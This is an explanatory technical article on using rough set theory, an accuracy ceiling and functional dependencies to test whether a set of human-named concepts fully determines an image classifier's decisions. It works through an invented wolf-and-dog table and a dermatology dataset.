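# Testing whether a human concept vocabulary suffices to explain a model's decisions

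## What it means for concepts to account for a model's decisions

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as a photograph to a species or an x-ray to a grade of disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose internal numbers mean little to a person who wants to know why an x-ray got a particular grade. Concept-based explanation relates the network's outputs to properties that people already have words for, such as "curved beak" or "irregular streaks". *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept broadly, as any function that gives each input a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). A concept vocabulary is the set of named, human-recognisable properties that someone offers as an explanation of a model's decisions.

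People choose these vocabularies, often from expert practice, but ordinary training on raw pixels does not confine a network to them. A network's output may depend on a skin feature that a dermatologist's checklist of seven leaves out. Before relying on any single explanation, it is therefore useful to know whether the vocabulary is rich enough to explain the decisions at all. Rough set theory, which the computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak introduced in the early 1980s to study objects through limited descriptions, makes this question precise.

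Rough set theory has been used little in research on neural networks' concepts. The only direct application known so far is *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro, 2026), which analysed the diagnosis labels in a set of skin images but did not analyse a model's outputs in the same way. For now, the account of how rough sets apply to a model's own decisions is therefore mostly derived from the theory's definitions.

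### The criterion

A concept vocabulary suffices for a model's decisions when no two inputs with the same concept values receive different decisions. Write U for the set of inputs, V for the vocabulary, a(x) for the value of concept a on input x, and d(x) for the model's decision on x. The criterion is then:

if a(x) = a(y) for every a in V, then d(x) = d(y), for all x and y in U.

Concepts account for a model's decisions if the decision is a function of the concept values. If two inputs have the same concept values but get different decisions, no such function exists. Otherwise, the function can be written as a table that lists every combination of values that occurs and the decision that goes with it. The criterion requires only that such a rule exist, so the rule may be long and ugly, and it may look nothing like the computation inside the network.

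In an invented example, a model labels each of ten photos "wolf" (W) or "dog" (D), and someone proposes to explain its decisions with three concepts: pointed ears (P), grey coat (G) and collar (C). Later sections return to this example.

| Photo | P | G | C | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | W |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | W |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | W |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | D |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | D |
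| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | D |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | D |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | D |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | W |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | D |

A table like this, with a row for each input, a column for each concept and a last column for the decision, is called a decision table. A concept profile is one combination of values on all the concepts, together with the inputs that share it. Photos 1 to 4 have the profile 110 (pointed ears, grey coat, no collar). The model outputs "wolf" for photos 1 to 3 and "dog" for photo 4, so this profile is inconsistent. Profile 100 is also inconsistent, because the model gives different outputs for photos 9 and 10. Profiles 111 and 001 are consistent. The three concepts do not suffice, because two profiles are inconsistent. If the concept values are correct, photo 4 must differ from photos 1 to 3 in some way that affects the output and that ears, coat and collar do not capture.

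Rough set theory has the same idea, with patients in place of photos. A small table in Ciucci's *Introduction to Rough Sets* lists two patients who both have high blood pressure, no headache, a temperature of 36–37 and muscle pain. One has a disease and the other does not, so the table is inconsistent.

One conflicting pair is enough to refute sufficiency, however many other inputs agree. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) applies similar reasoning to explanations of single decisions. Part of a connected graph cannot be a sufficient explanation of why the graph is connected, because the same part also occurs in some disconnected graph. Even the whole graph fails, since it can be a piece of a larger, disconnected one. These explanations are fragments of the input and may differ from one input to the next, whereas a concept vocabulary uses the same properties for every input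 and only their values change.

Adding a concept to the vocabulary can split a profile but can never merge two profiles, so a sufficient vocabulary stays sufficient when it grows. But a long enough list of concepts will give every photo its own profile, and then no conflict is possible whatever the model does.

### Two weaker claims

The evidence for concept-based explanations often supports only the claim that a concept matters to the decision, meaning that the output responds to it. This is a weaker claim than sufficiency. A well-known measure of this response is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The user supplies examples with and without a concept, such as stripes. The method finds a direction in one of the network's internal layers that separates the two groups, then measures how sensitive the score for a class is to movement along that direction. According to *GCAV* (2025),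 the results are inconsistent between layers. Even a perfectly stable sensitivity score would not establish sufficiency, because it covers one concept at a time and does not measure what else the output depends on.

In the wolf and dog table, the vocabulary that includes the collar fails, even though the collar looks important. Among photos with pointed ears and a grey coat, the model outputs "wolf" for three of the four without a collar and for neither of the two with one.

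A sufficient vocabulary can contain concepts that make no difference to the model, since adding a useless column to a consistent table leaves it consistent. Rough set theory removes these concepts by looking for a reduct, a minimal subset of concepts that still determines the same decisions. A concept may also determine the decisions in a table only because it always occurs with the feature the model responds to.

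The other weaker claim is that the concepts predict the decision well. The rule "wolf if the animal has pointed ears, a grey coat and no collar, otherwise dog" agrees with the model on eight of the ten photos. No rule that uses only these three concepts can do better, so the table's accuracy ceiling is 80%. The vocabulary cannot explain the model's decisions on the other two photos, even though 80% agreement might look like a good explanation. The rule is right on photos 1 to 3 only because it predicts the majority decision for their profile, which contains both decisions.

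Published results of this kind usually have a further gap, because they compare accuracy on the true labels rather than agreement with the original model's decisions. *SkinCon* (2023), which introduced a set of skin disease images with concept annotations by experts, converted a model's internal representation of each image into 22 concept scores and trained a simple predictor on those scores alone. The predictor matched or exceeded the original model's performance. This is good evidence that the scores contain much of the information needed for diagnosis, but weaker evidence about the original model's decisions, since two classifiers can be equally accurate and err on different images. If each is right on 80% of cases in a two-way choice, they may still disagree on as many as 40%.

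### Models with a concept layer and models without one

The question of sufficiency differs depending on whether the concepts are part of the model, as they are in a concept bottleneck model (CBM). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave this design its current name and form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A first network g maps the input to concept values, and a second function f maps those values to the label. The output is f(g(x)), so the input can influence it only through the concepts. They used ten clinical variables, including joint space narrowing and bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee x-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to distinguish 200 species of bird.

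Koh and colleagues trained the two parts independently, one after the other, or jointly. On the x-rays all three versions did about as well as an ordinary network or slightly better. On the birds the ordinary network had an error rate of 17.5%, the joint version 19.9% and the other two about 24%. The design is useful in practice because a person can correct the concepts the model predicts. A radiologist who sees that the model has wrongly registered a bone spur can change that value, and the model then uses the corrected value to compute the grade.

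CBMs differ in what the first part passes to the second. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) formally defines the two main types. In both, the first network produces a probability for each concept. A hard CBM turns each probability into a definite value before passing it on, by applying a threshold or, where concepts are mutually exclusive, by picking the most probable one. A soft CBM passes on the probabilities themselves.

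A hard CBM automatically meets the sufficiency criterion if the table contains the model's own predicted concept values. Its label is a fixed function of those values, so two inputs with the same predicted profile always receive the same label. Meeting the criterion this way does not show whether the concepts mean what their names suggest. The test becomes informative when the table contains annotated values, assigned by an outside judge. If the model wrongly predicts the collar concept in one photo but not in another, the two photos can have the same annotated profile and still receive different labels.

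Even a soft CBM's own predictions can conflict. Suppose two photos have collar scores of 0.55 and 0.95 and the same scores for every other concept. Both collar scores round to "collar", but the second part of the model receives the unrounded scores and may produce different labels. The exact score can carry information that the concept's name does not cover. Researchers call this problem leakage, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found that it is often unavoidable in soft CBMs. So even with the bottleneck, an explanation in terms of present and absent concepts needs to be checked against the soft model's decisions.

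Post-hoc explanation methods such as TCAV start from a finished model that has no concept layer. The concept values come from human annotators or from probes, which are small predictors trained to read a concept off the network's internal state. Nothing in the architecture makes the decision pass through the vocabulary, so whether the vocabulary suffices is an open empirical question. Probes can also be inaccurate. When Koh and colleagues used linear probes to read the bird attributes off an ordinary network, the average error was 9.3%, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models' own concept predictions. A table filled in from inaccurate probes may show conflicts that better concept values would remove.

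Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that concept vocabularies for real datasets are typically incomplete. Concept annotations are expensive, and the concepts a task will need are hard to know in advance. For example, a list without "scales" will work poorly for recognising reptiles. Most concept-based models nevertheless rest on the implicit assumption that the concepts describe the task completely. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this assumption as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, which means that once the concepts C are known, the input X gives almost no further information about the label Y.

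The sufficiency criterion follows from this condition if one puts the model's decision in place of the label and demands exactly zero. With H for entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty,

I(decision; input | concepts) = H(decision | concepts) − H(decision | input, concepts).

The last term is zero for a model that always gives the same output for the same input. This leaves H(decision | concepts), which is zero exactly when inputs with the same profile always get the same decision. For labels, the last term can be above zero, since two doctors may label the same image differently.

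### Rough sets

*Rough sets* (Pawlak, 1982) develops its theory with medical examples. An expert picks out the patients who have a certain disease, and a student who knows only the patients' symptoms tries to reconstruct the expert's selection. In general the student cannot do so exactly, and the theory describes how close the student can come. Here, the model is the expert, and the student is anyone who knows only the concept values.

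The formulas below follow Pawlak and Skowron (2007), in *Rudiments of rough sets*, with concepts in place of their general term "attributes". The starting point is indiscernibility. Two inputs are indiscernible when the vocabulary cannot tell them apart:

x I(V) y if and only if a(x) = a(y) for every a in V.

This relation divides U into groups of mutually indiscernible inputs, which are the concept profiles. Write [x] for the profile that contains x. Now take any set X of inputs, for instance all the photos for which the model outputs "wolf". In general X will cut across some profiles, so that no description in terms of the concepts picks out exactly its members. Pawlak's solution is to enclose X between two sets that the concepts can describe:

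lower(X) = {x in U : [x] ⊆ X}

upper(X) = {x in U : [x] ∩ X ≠ ∅}

The lower approximation contains the inputs whose whole profile lies inside X, so their concept values guarantee membership. The upper approximation contains the inputs whose profile has at least one member in X, so their concept values leave membership possible. The difference between them is the boundary of X:

boundary(X) = upper(X) − lower(X).

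In the invented table, the "wolf" set is {1, 2, 3, 9}. Its lower approximation is empty, because each "wolf" photo shares its profile with a "dog" photo. Its upper approximation is {1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 10}. The "dog" set is {4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10}. Its lower approximation is {5, 6, 7, 8}, and its upper approximation is all ten photos. Both sets have the boundary {1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 10}. The vocabulary therefore fails unevenly, since some combinations of ears, coat and collar guarantee the output "dog" but none guarantees "wolf".

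Putting together the lower approximations for all the decisions gives the positive region, the set of inputs whose concept values fix their decision. Everything else is the boundary region, which consists of all inputs in inconsistent profiles:

POS = the union of lower(X) over all decision sets X

BND = U − POS

The share of inputs in the positive region is the quality of classification:

γ = |POS| / |U|.

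*Rough classification* (Pawlak, 1984) introduced the measure under that name and defined it as the sum of the sizes of the lower approximations divided by the size of U. Pawlak and Skowron also interpret it as the degree to which the decision depends on the attributes. When γ = 1, the decision depends entirely on the attributes, every profile is consistent, and the sufficiency criterion holds. When γ = 0, every input shares its profile with another input that received a different decision. Four of the ten photos in the table are in the positive region, so γ = 4/10 = 0.4.

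The γ of 0.4 is half the 80% agreement that the best rule achieves, because a single photo with a different output moves every photo with the same profile into the boundary region. If the model had output "wolf" for photo 4, the profile 110 would be consistent and γ would rise to 0.8. Calculating γ requires no assumptions about probabilities, which Pawlak and Skowron consider the main advantage of the rough set approach. For the same reason, γ describes only the inputs in the table, and any conclusion about other inputs needs a separate argument.

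Nápoles and colleagues calculated these quantities for Derm7pt, a collection of 1,011 images of skin lesions annotated for the seven criteria of a melanoma checklist. The images fall into 305 concept profiles, of which 50 are inconsistent. These 50 contain 306 images, leaving 705 in the positive region, so γ = 705/1,011, or about 0.70. In one conflicting pair, both images are annotated with hairpin-shaped blood vessels and none of the other six criteria, but one lesion is a melanoma and the other is a seborrheic keratosis, a benign growth.

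The last column of their table holds the diagnosis, so a γ of 0.70 measures how far the checklist determines the diagnosis in this dataset. To test a model, one would replace that column with the model's outputs and repeat the calculation, but conflicting outputs would mean something different from conflicting diagnoses. Two images with the same profile can have different diagnoses because someone mislabelled one of them. A deterministic model's outputs contain no such labelling mistakes, so if they differ for two images with the same profile, the images must differ in a way that affects the output but that the recorded concept values miss. Either an annotator entered a wrong value or the vocabulary has no concept for the difference.

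## Building the table of concepts and decisions

The value of γ depends on choices made before any calculation. The ten wolf and dog photos gave γ = 0.4, but changing the last column, getting one concept value wrong or adding a column can change γ to 0.3, 0.8 or 1.

### Whose decision fills the last column

The last column can hold either the true label of each input or the model's output. With true labels, γ measures how far the concepts determine the right answer in a dataset, and the calculation involves no model. With outputs, γ measures how far the concepts account for what the model does.

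Suppose the animals in photos 1 to 4 are wolves and the other six are dogs. Each profile then contains only one kind of animal, so γ for the true labels is 1. γ for the model's outputs is still 0.4, because the model outputs "dog" for the wolf in photo 4 and "wolf" for the dog in photo 9. Ears, coat and collar are enough to tell the wolves from the dogs here, but they do not account for how the model sorts them.

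The published work closest to this test uses true labels. Huang, Li and Lin (2026), in *DermKG*, grouped 3,230 skin images from SkinCon by their expert values on 48 concepts and found only 813 different profiles. One profile, plaque with erythema (redness), covered 11.1% of the images. Across 113 diseases, the accuracy ceiling was 38.9%. This limit applies to any classifier that receives only the concept values, so it gives no information about a network that receives the pixels.

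Two nearly identical cases can have conflicting true labels simply because different doctors labelled them. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, expert pathologists reviewed 792 slides and reached a kappa of 0.701. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the category with the least agreement, kappa was 0.428. In *From Classification to Cross-Modal Understanding* (2025), three experts labelled 500 patches of kidney tissue and all chose the same class for 73.0% of them.

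Label noise cannot explain a conflict between a deterministic model's outputs. The model always gives the same output for the same input, so two inputs with different outputs must differ in a way that affects the output.

This argument does not depend on the true labels. Perhaps the model learned to output "dog" for photos like photo 4 because someone labelled many similar wolves as dogs in the training data. But photo 4 must still differ in some way from photos 1 to 3, or the model would give all four the same output.

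The argument requires the model to be deterministic in practice. Random cropping of images, random sampling of answers, or dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network) can change the output for an unchanged input. Running every input several times will usually reveal such changes. If the outputs vary, the tester can switch off the randomness or record the most frequent output.

### Who assigns the concept values

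A conflict between outputs may still come from a wrong concept value, and such errors can raise or lower γ. If an annotator overlooks the collar in photo 5, that photo joins photos 1 to 4 in profile 110, and γ falls from 0.4 to 0.3. If the annotator instead records a collar in photo 4 where there is none, photo 4 joins photos 5 and 6, which also have the output "dog". Photos 1 to 3 then form a consistent profile, which hides a real conflict and raises γ to 0.8.

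Small error rates add up, because a profile is correct only if every value in it is correct. If each concept has a 5% error rate and the errors are independent, about 70% of inputs would have a correct profile with seven concepts, but only about 9% would with 48.

Agreement between experts varies greatly by concept. In *Influence of Atopic Dermatitis on the Dermoscopic Phenotype of Positive Patch Test*, raters who examined magnified skin reactions agreed on 83.8% to 97.4% of cases before any discussion, depending on the feature. In *Independent Multicentre Validation of the 'Six‐Point' Model for Malignant Transformation Risk*, complete agreement on six features of mouth tissue ranged from 28% to 91%. The feature with 91% agreement had a kappa of only 0.33, which can happen when almost every case has the same value, so raters would often agree by chance.

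Errors that experts share are harder to find because the experts agree. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) compared SkinCon images of the same disease on light and dark skin. The odds that erythema (redness) was annotated were about one-sixth as high on dark skin. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so annotators may have missed it, but a check against dermatologists' captions could not confirm this. A concept model trained on these annotations reproduced much of the pattern on new images. Three automatic detectors of labelling errors were worse at finding likely omissions than a baseline that used only the disease's name.

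If experts miss erythema (redness) on dark skin, two images can share a recorded profile while only one shows erythema. A model that responds to the redness may then give the two images different outputs. This conflict would look like evidence that the model uses a feature missing from the vocabulary, even though the vocabulary already includes erythema.

A single non-expert crowd worker annotated each image in CUB, the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used, so the dataset can't be used to measure agreement between workers. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared the workers' values with those of GPT-4.1, a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text). Given only a concept's name and a grid of 25 images, GPT-4.1 matched the workers on 65.9% of values. Adding reference images raised the match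 to 69.5%, and showing the images one at a time raised it to 74.0%. Both the workers and GPT-4.1 make mistakes, so the 26% disagreement in the last setup is not GPT-4.1's error rate.

An automatic annotator's performance on one dataset is also a poor guide to its performance on another. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested three annotators against reference values. On CUB, the object detector Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, so it made few false detections and missed few concepts. On computer-generated images of simple coloured objects, its precision was 0.18 and its recall 0.64. Newer annotators may do better, but a tester still needs to check a sample of their values by hand on the images being used.

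**The model's own concept layer.** A concept bottleneck model supplies concept values without extra work, but their accuracy varies just as widely. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) measured this accuracy with F1, a score that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect predictions. Models trained on complete human annotations scored 0.99 on the coloured objects, 0.86 on CUB, 0.77 on celebrity faces and 0.65 on skin lesions. Models that learned their concepts from vision-language models mostly scored between 0.42 and 0.58. A more specialised model in *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) reached 0.778 on Derm7pt and 0.820 on SkinCon.

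A concept score may also have little to do with the concept's name. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built bottleneck models whose "concepts" were random strings of letters, and the models still classified more than 85% of images correctly in a task with 100 classes. If people will read the explanation in ordinary words, it is better to test it with concept values annotated by people who have not seen the model's output.

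### One value per image or one per class

Some datasets record concept values for a whole class and copy them to every image in it. This example uses three invented bird species to show how copying affects the table. Tarn finches have a red crown and plain wings, moor finches have a red crown and barred wings, and fen finches have a plain crown and barred wings. A model correctly identifies all six of the following images.

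| Image | Model's output | Visible in the image (red crown, barred wing) | Copied from the species (red crown, barred wing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tarn | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 (head turned away) | tarn | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | moor | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 4 (wing hidden) | moor | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | fen | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 6 (wing hidden) | fen | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

With the visible values, image 1 conflicts with image 4 and image 2 conflicts with image 6, so γ = 2/6. The model must be using something besides the visible crown and wing bars, such as the shape of the bill. With the copied values, every conflict disappears and γ = 1.

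If no two species have the same list of copied values, the values identify the species and each profile contains exactly one. A table of true labels is then consistent whatever the images show. A table of model outputs is consistent exactly when the model gives all images of a species the same output, so the test checks only how uniformly the model treats each species, and any perfectly accurate model passes it.

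Class-level values can also create false conflicts. Suppose the model had output "tarn" for image 4. The visible values would account for that output, since image 1 has the same profile and the same output. But in the table of copied values, image 4 would conflict with image 3.

Koh and colleagues gave all CUB images of a species the same concept values by majority vote. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that these class-level values match the original image-level ones for only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Anyone who applies the test to CUB should therefore start from the original values.

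Annotation can also leak the class into the table. One method that De Santis and colleagues examined looks for a concept only in images of the classes assigned to that concept. When they replaced the concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the model still came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network while using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured 91.3% accuracy for automatic concept values on 400 hand-annotated industrial images, but their prompt gave the annotator the type of object and the defect, so the values may partly reflect the label. For the sufficiency test, an annotator should see only the image and the definition of the concept.

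### How finely to divide the values

Adding a concept never lowers γ. Let V be a vocabulary and V′ a larger vocabulary that contains V. Let [x] be the profile of x under V and [x]′ its profile under V′.

1. If y is in [x]′, then x and y agree on every concept in V′, and so on every concept in V. Hence [x]′ ⊆ [x].
2. If x is in the positive region under V, all inputs in [x] have the same decision. By step 1, so do all inputs in [x]′, and x is in the positive region under V′.
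3. The positive region under V′ therefore contains the positive region under V. The number of inputs has not changed, so γ(V) ≤ γ(V′).

The same proof covers added cut points. Suppose a collar score runs from 0 to 1 and the table splits it at 0.5 into "no collar" and "collar". Adding a second cut at 0.9 has the same effect as adding a column for "score of at least 0.9". Moving a cut, however, can lower γ, because it can group inputs that the old cut separated.

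At the extreme, adding the photo's file number as a column gives every photo its own profile and makes γ = 1. The resulting rule just lists the decision for each photo (photo 1 is "wolf", photo 4 is "dog", and so on). It would fit just as well if the decisions had been made by coin toss, and it doesn't predict the decision for an eleventh photo. Permutation tests, which shuffle the decisions and recalculate γ, can detect this kind of meaningless fit.

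A large vocabulary can come close to giving each image its own profile, which would explain a decision no better than a file number. In Huang and colleagues' data, the five most common profiles cover 31% of the images, leaving fewer than three images per profile on average for the other 808. A profile with a single image is always consistent, because no other image shares it. Unrounded concept scores make the problem worse, since hardly any two images have identical scores on every concept.

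A cut therefore needs a justification other than a higher γ. "Collar partly visible" might be a reasonable third value if annotators can recognise it. A cut at 0.83 chosen because it removes a conflict lacks that justification. It is safest to fix the concepts and cuts before looking at the decision column.

The table should have separate values for "not recorded" and "absent", even though the extra value, like any finer division, may raise γ. Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, took some of their concept values from captions and warn that this tends to confuse features the caption does not mention with absent ones.

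### Which inputs and how detailed a decision

A small table can look consistent just because it has few rows that could conflict. With only photos 1, 5, 7 and 9, for example, each photo has its own profile, so γ = 1. Repeated inputs also distort γ. Ten more copies of photo 7 would raise it for the full table from 4/10 to 14/20 without adding any information about the model. Wermelinger and colleagues left out a large skin dataset because 378,678 of its 423,016 captions were exact repeats. SkinCon also has many near-duplicates. Li and colleagues removed them, which cut the 3,230 images to 2,217, but Huang and colleagues calculated their ceilings on all 3,230.

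A network that has memorised its training images will output their labels, so a table of its outputs on those images would copy the table of true labels. New images from the setting where people will use the model are a better choice, with enough per profile for conflicts to appear.

The decisions in the last column can also be recorded at different levels of detail. When Huang and colleagues merged the 113 diseases into nine categories, the accuracy ceiling rose from 38.9% to 77.6%, and with three broad groups it reached 82.2%. Merging decisions can never lower the ceiling, since a rule that picks the right disease also picks the right category. It also can't lower γ, because inputs that shared a decision before the merge still share one afterwards. The rise is therefore not evidence of a better vocabulary. With nine categories, always answering "inflammatory" would be right for 65.1% of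 images.

The decision recorded for a model's output is usually the top class, the one with the highest probability, which hides differences in confidence. If the model gives photo 7 a 2% probability of "wolf" and photo 8 a 45% probability, both count as "dog" and their shared profile is consistent. If the decisions are instead probability bands 25 percentage points wide, the two photos fall into different bands, and γ drops from 0.4 to 0.2 if photos 5 and 6 still share a band. Any boundary also separates some nearly equal outputs, such as 49% and 51%, so it helps to keep the probabilities next to the decisions in the table.

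The best boundary is the one people act on. If a clinic refers every patient whose predicted probability of melanoma exceeds 10%, the decision to explain is whether the output leads to a referral, even when the model's top class is "benign".

### What to report

Anyone who publishes a result of this test should state:

- whether the last column holds true labels or model outputs, and whether repeated runs gave the same outputs;
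- who or what assigned the concept values, what information they had, and their error or agreement rate on a checked sample;
- whether the values describe each input or a whole class;
- the full list of concepts and cut points, when the testers fixed them, and how many profiles contain only one input;
- where the inputs came from, how many there were, whether the model had trained on them, and how the testers handled duplicates;
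- whether the decision is the top class, a merged category or a band of probability, with the exact boundaries.

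## Measuring how far the concepts fix the decisions

For the wolf and dog table, γ is 0.4 and the accuracy ceiling is 80%. Both reach their maximum exactly when every profile is consistent, but otherwise they can differ widely. γ excludes every input in an inconsistent profile, whereas the ceiling excludes only those whose decision differs from their profile's majority.

### Deriving the accuracy ceiling

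A rule that uses only the concept values has to give the same answer to every input in a profile. Here n(p) is the number of inputs in profile p, and m(p) is the number of those inputs that received the profile's most common decision.

1. Whatever answer the rule gives for p, it is right only on the inputs in p that received that decision. There are at most m(p) of them.
2. Over the whole table, the rule is therefore right on at most the sum of m(p) over all profiles.
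3. The majority rule, which gives each profile its most common decision, is right on exactly that many inputs. So the limit in step 2 cannot be any lower.

Dividing by the number of inputs gives the ceiling:

ceiling = (sum of m(p) over all profiles) / |U|.

| Profile | Photos | Model's outputs | Majority count m(p) | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1–4 | W, W, W, D | 3 | 0.25 |
| 111 | 5, 6 | D, D | 2 | 0 |
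| 001 | 7, 8 | D, D | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 9, 10 | W, D | 1 | 0.5 |

The majority counts add up to 8, so the ceiling is 8/10. For profile 100, the rule can answer either "wolf" or "dog" and will be right on one photo.

The proof applies to any rule, so even a large neural network that receives only the values for ears, coat and collar cannot exceed 80%, however long it trains. Random answers do not help, because the expected score of a random rule is an average of the scores of fixed rules.

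The last column of the table gives the conflict ratio, the share of a profile's inputs that did not receive its most common decision:

conflict ratio of p = 1 − m(p)/n(p).

Nápoles and colleagues use the conflict ratio for tables with two decisions, where it cannot exceed 0.5. With more decisions it can be higher. For example, three inputs with the same profile and three different decisions have a conflict ratio of 2/3.

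### Why γ is lower than the ceiling

The conflict ratio links the two measures:

1 − ceiling = (1 − γ) × (average conflict ratio of the boundary inputs).

The average is over inputs, so profiles with more inputs have more weight. In the wolf and dog table, four boundary photos have a ratio of 0.25 and two have a ratio of 0.5, which gives an average of 1/3. Multiplying this by the boundary's share of 0.6 gives 0.2, the fraction of the table that no rule can reproduce.

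With two possible decisions, the average conflict ratio is at most 0.5, so the ceiling is at least (1 + γ)/2. For example, if γ is 0.4, the ceiling is at least 70%. The ceiling can be close to 100% even when γ is 0, if every profile is large and has a single exception.

Le Guilly, Capo and colleagues found something like this in a French database of refrigerated vehicles. In *Attempt to better trust classification models*, they wanted to predict whether a vehicle's insulation would age a lot or a little in twelve years, from features such as its manufacturer, type of insulation and cargo. They had clean records for 1,158 vehicles. Every vehicle had the same feature values as at least one vehicle in the other category, so γ was 0, yet the ceiling was 86.73%. Le Guilly and colleagues suggest that a few vehicles conflicted with almost all the others.

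γ is more useful for explaining one particular decision, because the concepts guarantee the decision only in the positive region. The ceiling is more useful for finding a simple rule that imitates the model on most inputs. Düntsch and Gediga (2019) point out in *Confusion matrices and rough set data analysis* that rough sets do not require a single answer. An input in the boundary region belongs to the upper approximations of several decisions, whereas a classifier must assign it to one. In their example, six items fall into four groups, one of which is a mixed pair. A classifier gets five of the six right, but γ is only 4/6.

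A ceiling also needs to be compared with a baseline. Always answering "dog" agrees with the model on six of the ten photos, so the three concepts raise the best possible agreement from 60% to 80%. If the model output "dog" for 95% of photos, every vocabulary would have a ceiling of at least 95%, even one containing only an irrelevant concept such as the day of the week.

### The same measures in database research

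In a database, a functional dependency holds from one set of columns to another when any two rows that agree on the first set also agree on the second. The sufficiency criterion is therefore that a functional dependency holds from the concepts to the decision.

Real tables often break a dependency in a few rows, for instance because of typing errors, so database researchers need to measure how nearly it holds. Jyrki Kivinen and Heikki Mannila proposed three error measures for this in 1995:

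| Measure | Definition | Wolf and dog table |
|---|---|---|
| g1 | share of all ordered pairs of rows that conflict | 8/100 = 0.08 |
| g2 | share of rows that conflict with at least one other row | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| g3 | smallest share of rows whose deletion removes every conflict | 2/10 = 0.2 |

The g2 error is 1 − γ, since the rows that conflict with another row are exactly the boundary region. The g3 error is 1 − ceiling. To make a profile consistent with the fewest deletions, we keep the largest group of rows that share a decision, which has m(p) rows, and delete the other n(p) − m(p). The deleted rows are the ones that the majority rule gets wrong. In the wolf and dog table, deleting photo 4 and either photo 9 or photo 10 is enough.

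*Measuring Approximate Functional Dependencies* (Parciak, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) turns these errors into scores, where 1 means the dependency holds perfectly. In that form, g2 is γ and g3 is the accuracy ceiling. The g3 score cannot fall to 0, because a rule always gets at least one input per profile right. That guaranteed agreement inflates the score of a table with few inputs per profile, and *Strength Is Not Value* (2026) describes a normalised version of g3 that corrects for it. Parciak and colleagues found that even this version is sensitive to how unevenly the decisions are distributed, which is another reason to report a baseline.

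The ceiling was therefore already known when Nápoles and colleagues proved it for skin images. Le Guilly, Petit and Scuturici had shown in *Evaluating Classification Feasibility Using Functional Dependencies* that functional dependencies give a tight upper bound on a classifier's accuracy. Faure--Giovagnoli, Le Guilly and colleagues (2021) then built g3 into *ADESIT*, a tool for checking a dataset before training a model on it. Nápoles and colleagues applied the idea to a concept vocabulary.

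Counting majorities works only if inputs are grouped by exactly equal concept values. With continuous concept scores, a tester may prefer to treat 0.55 and 0.56 as equal. Faure--Giovagnoli and colleagues allow this by setting a tolerance for each column. But inputs then no longer fall into separate profiles, because 0.50 can be close enough to 0.55, and 0.55 to 0.60, without 0.50 being close enough to 0.60. Finding the smallest set of rows to delete becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and their tool also offers approximate bounds. The resulting ceiling applies only to rules that give similar inputs the same answer, and a soft CBM need not follow such a rule.

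### What the Derm7pt study found

Nápoles and colleagues reduced the diagnosis in Derm7pt to two values, melanoma (252 images) and non-melanoma (759 images). With these two values, 50 of the 305 profiles are inconsistent and 705 of the 1,011 images lie in the positive region (γ = 0.697).

The majority counts of the 50 inconsistent profiles add up to 226. The best rule is therefore right on 705 + 226 = 931 images, and the ceiling is 931/1,011, or 92.1%. Always answering "non-melanoma" is right on 75.1% of images. The checklist can therefore reduce wrong answers from 252 to 80.

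**How mixed the profiles are.** The conflict ratios of the 50 inconsistent profiles average 0.31, and nine profiles reach the maximum of 0.5. Nápoles and colleagues treat ratios below 0.2 as the range of annotation noise and take the higher average as a sign of genuine uncertainty. But the ratio is a poor guide to uncertainty because it depends on profile size. One wrong diagnosis in a profile of two images gives a ratio of 0.5, and no inconsistent profile with fewer than six images can have a ratio below 0.2. The inconsistent profiles contain about six images on average. Of the five profiles that the study lists as most ambiguous, one contains four images and the other four contain only two each, so a single mistake could explain the conflict in each of those four.

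**Melanomas in the boundary region.** The boundary region contains 136 of the 252 melanomas (54.0%) but only 170 of the 759 non-melanomas (22.4%). A rule that answers "melanoma" only for profiles that guarantee it would find 116 melanomas, fewer than half, which is a serious limitation for a checklist meant to detect melanoma.

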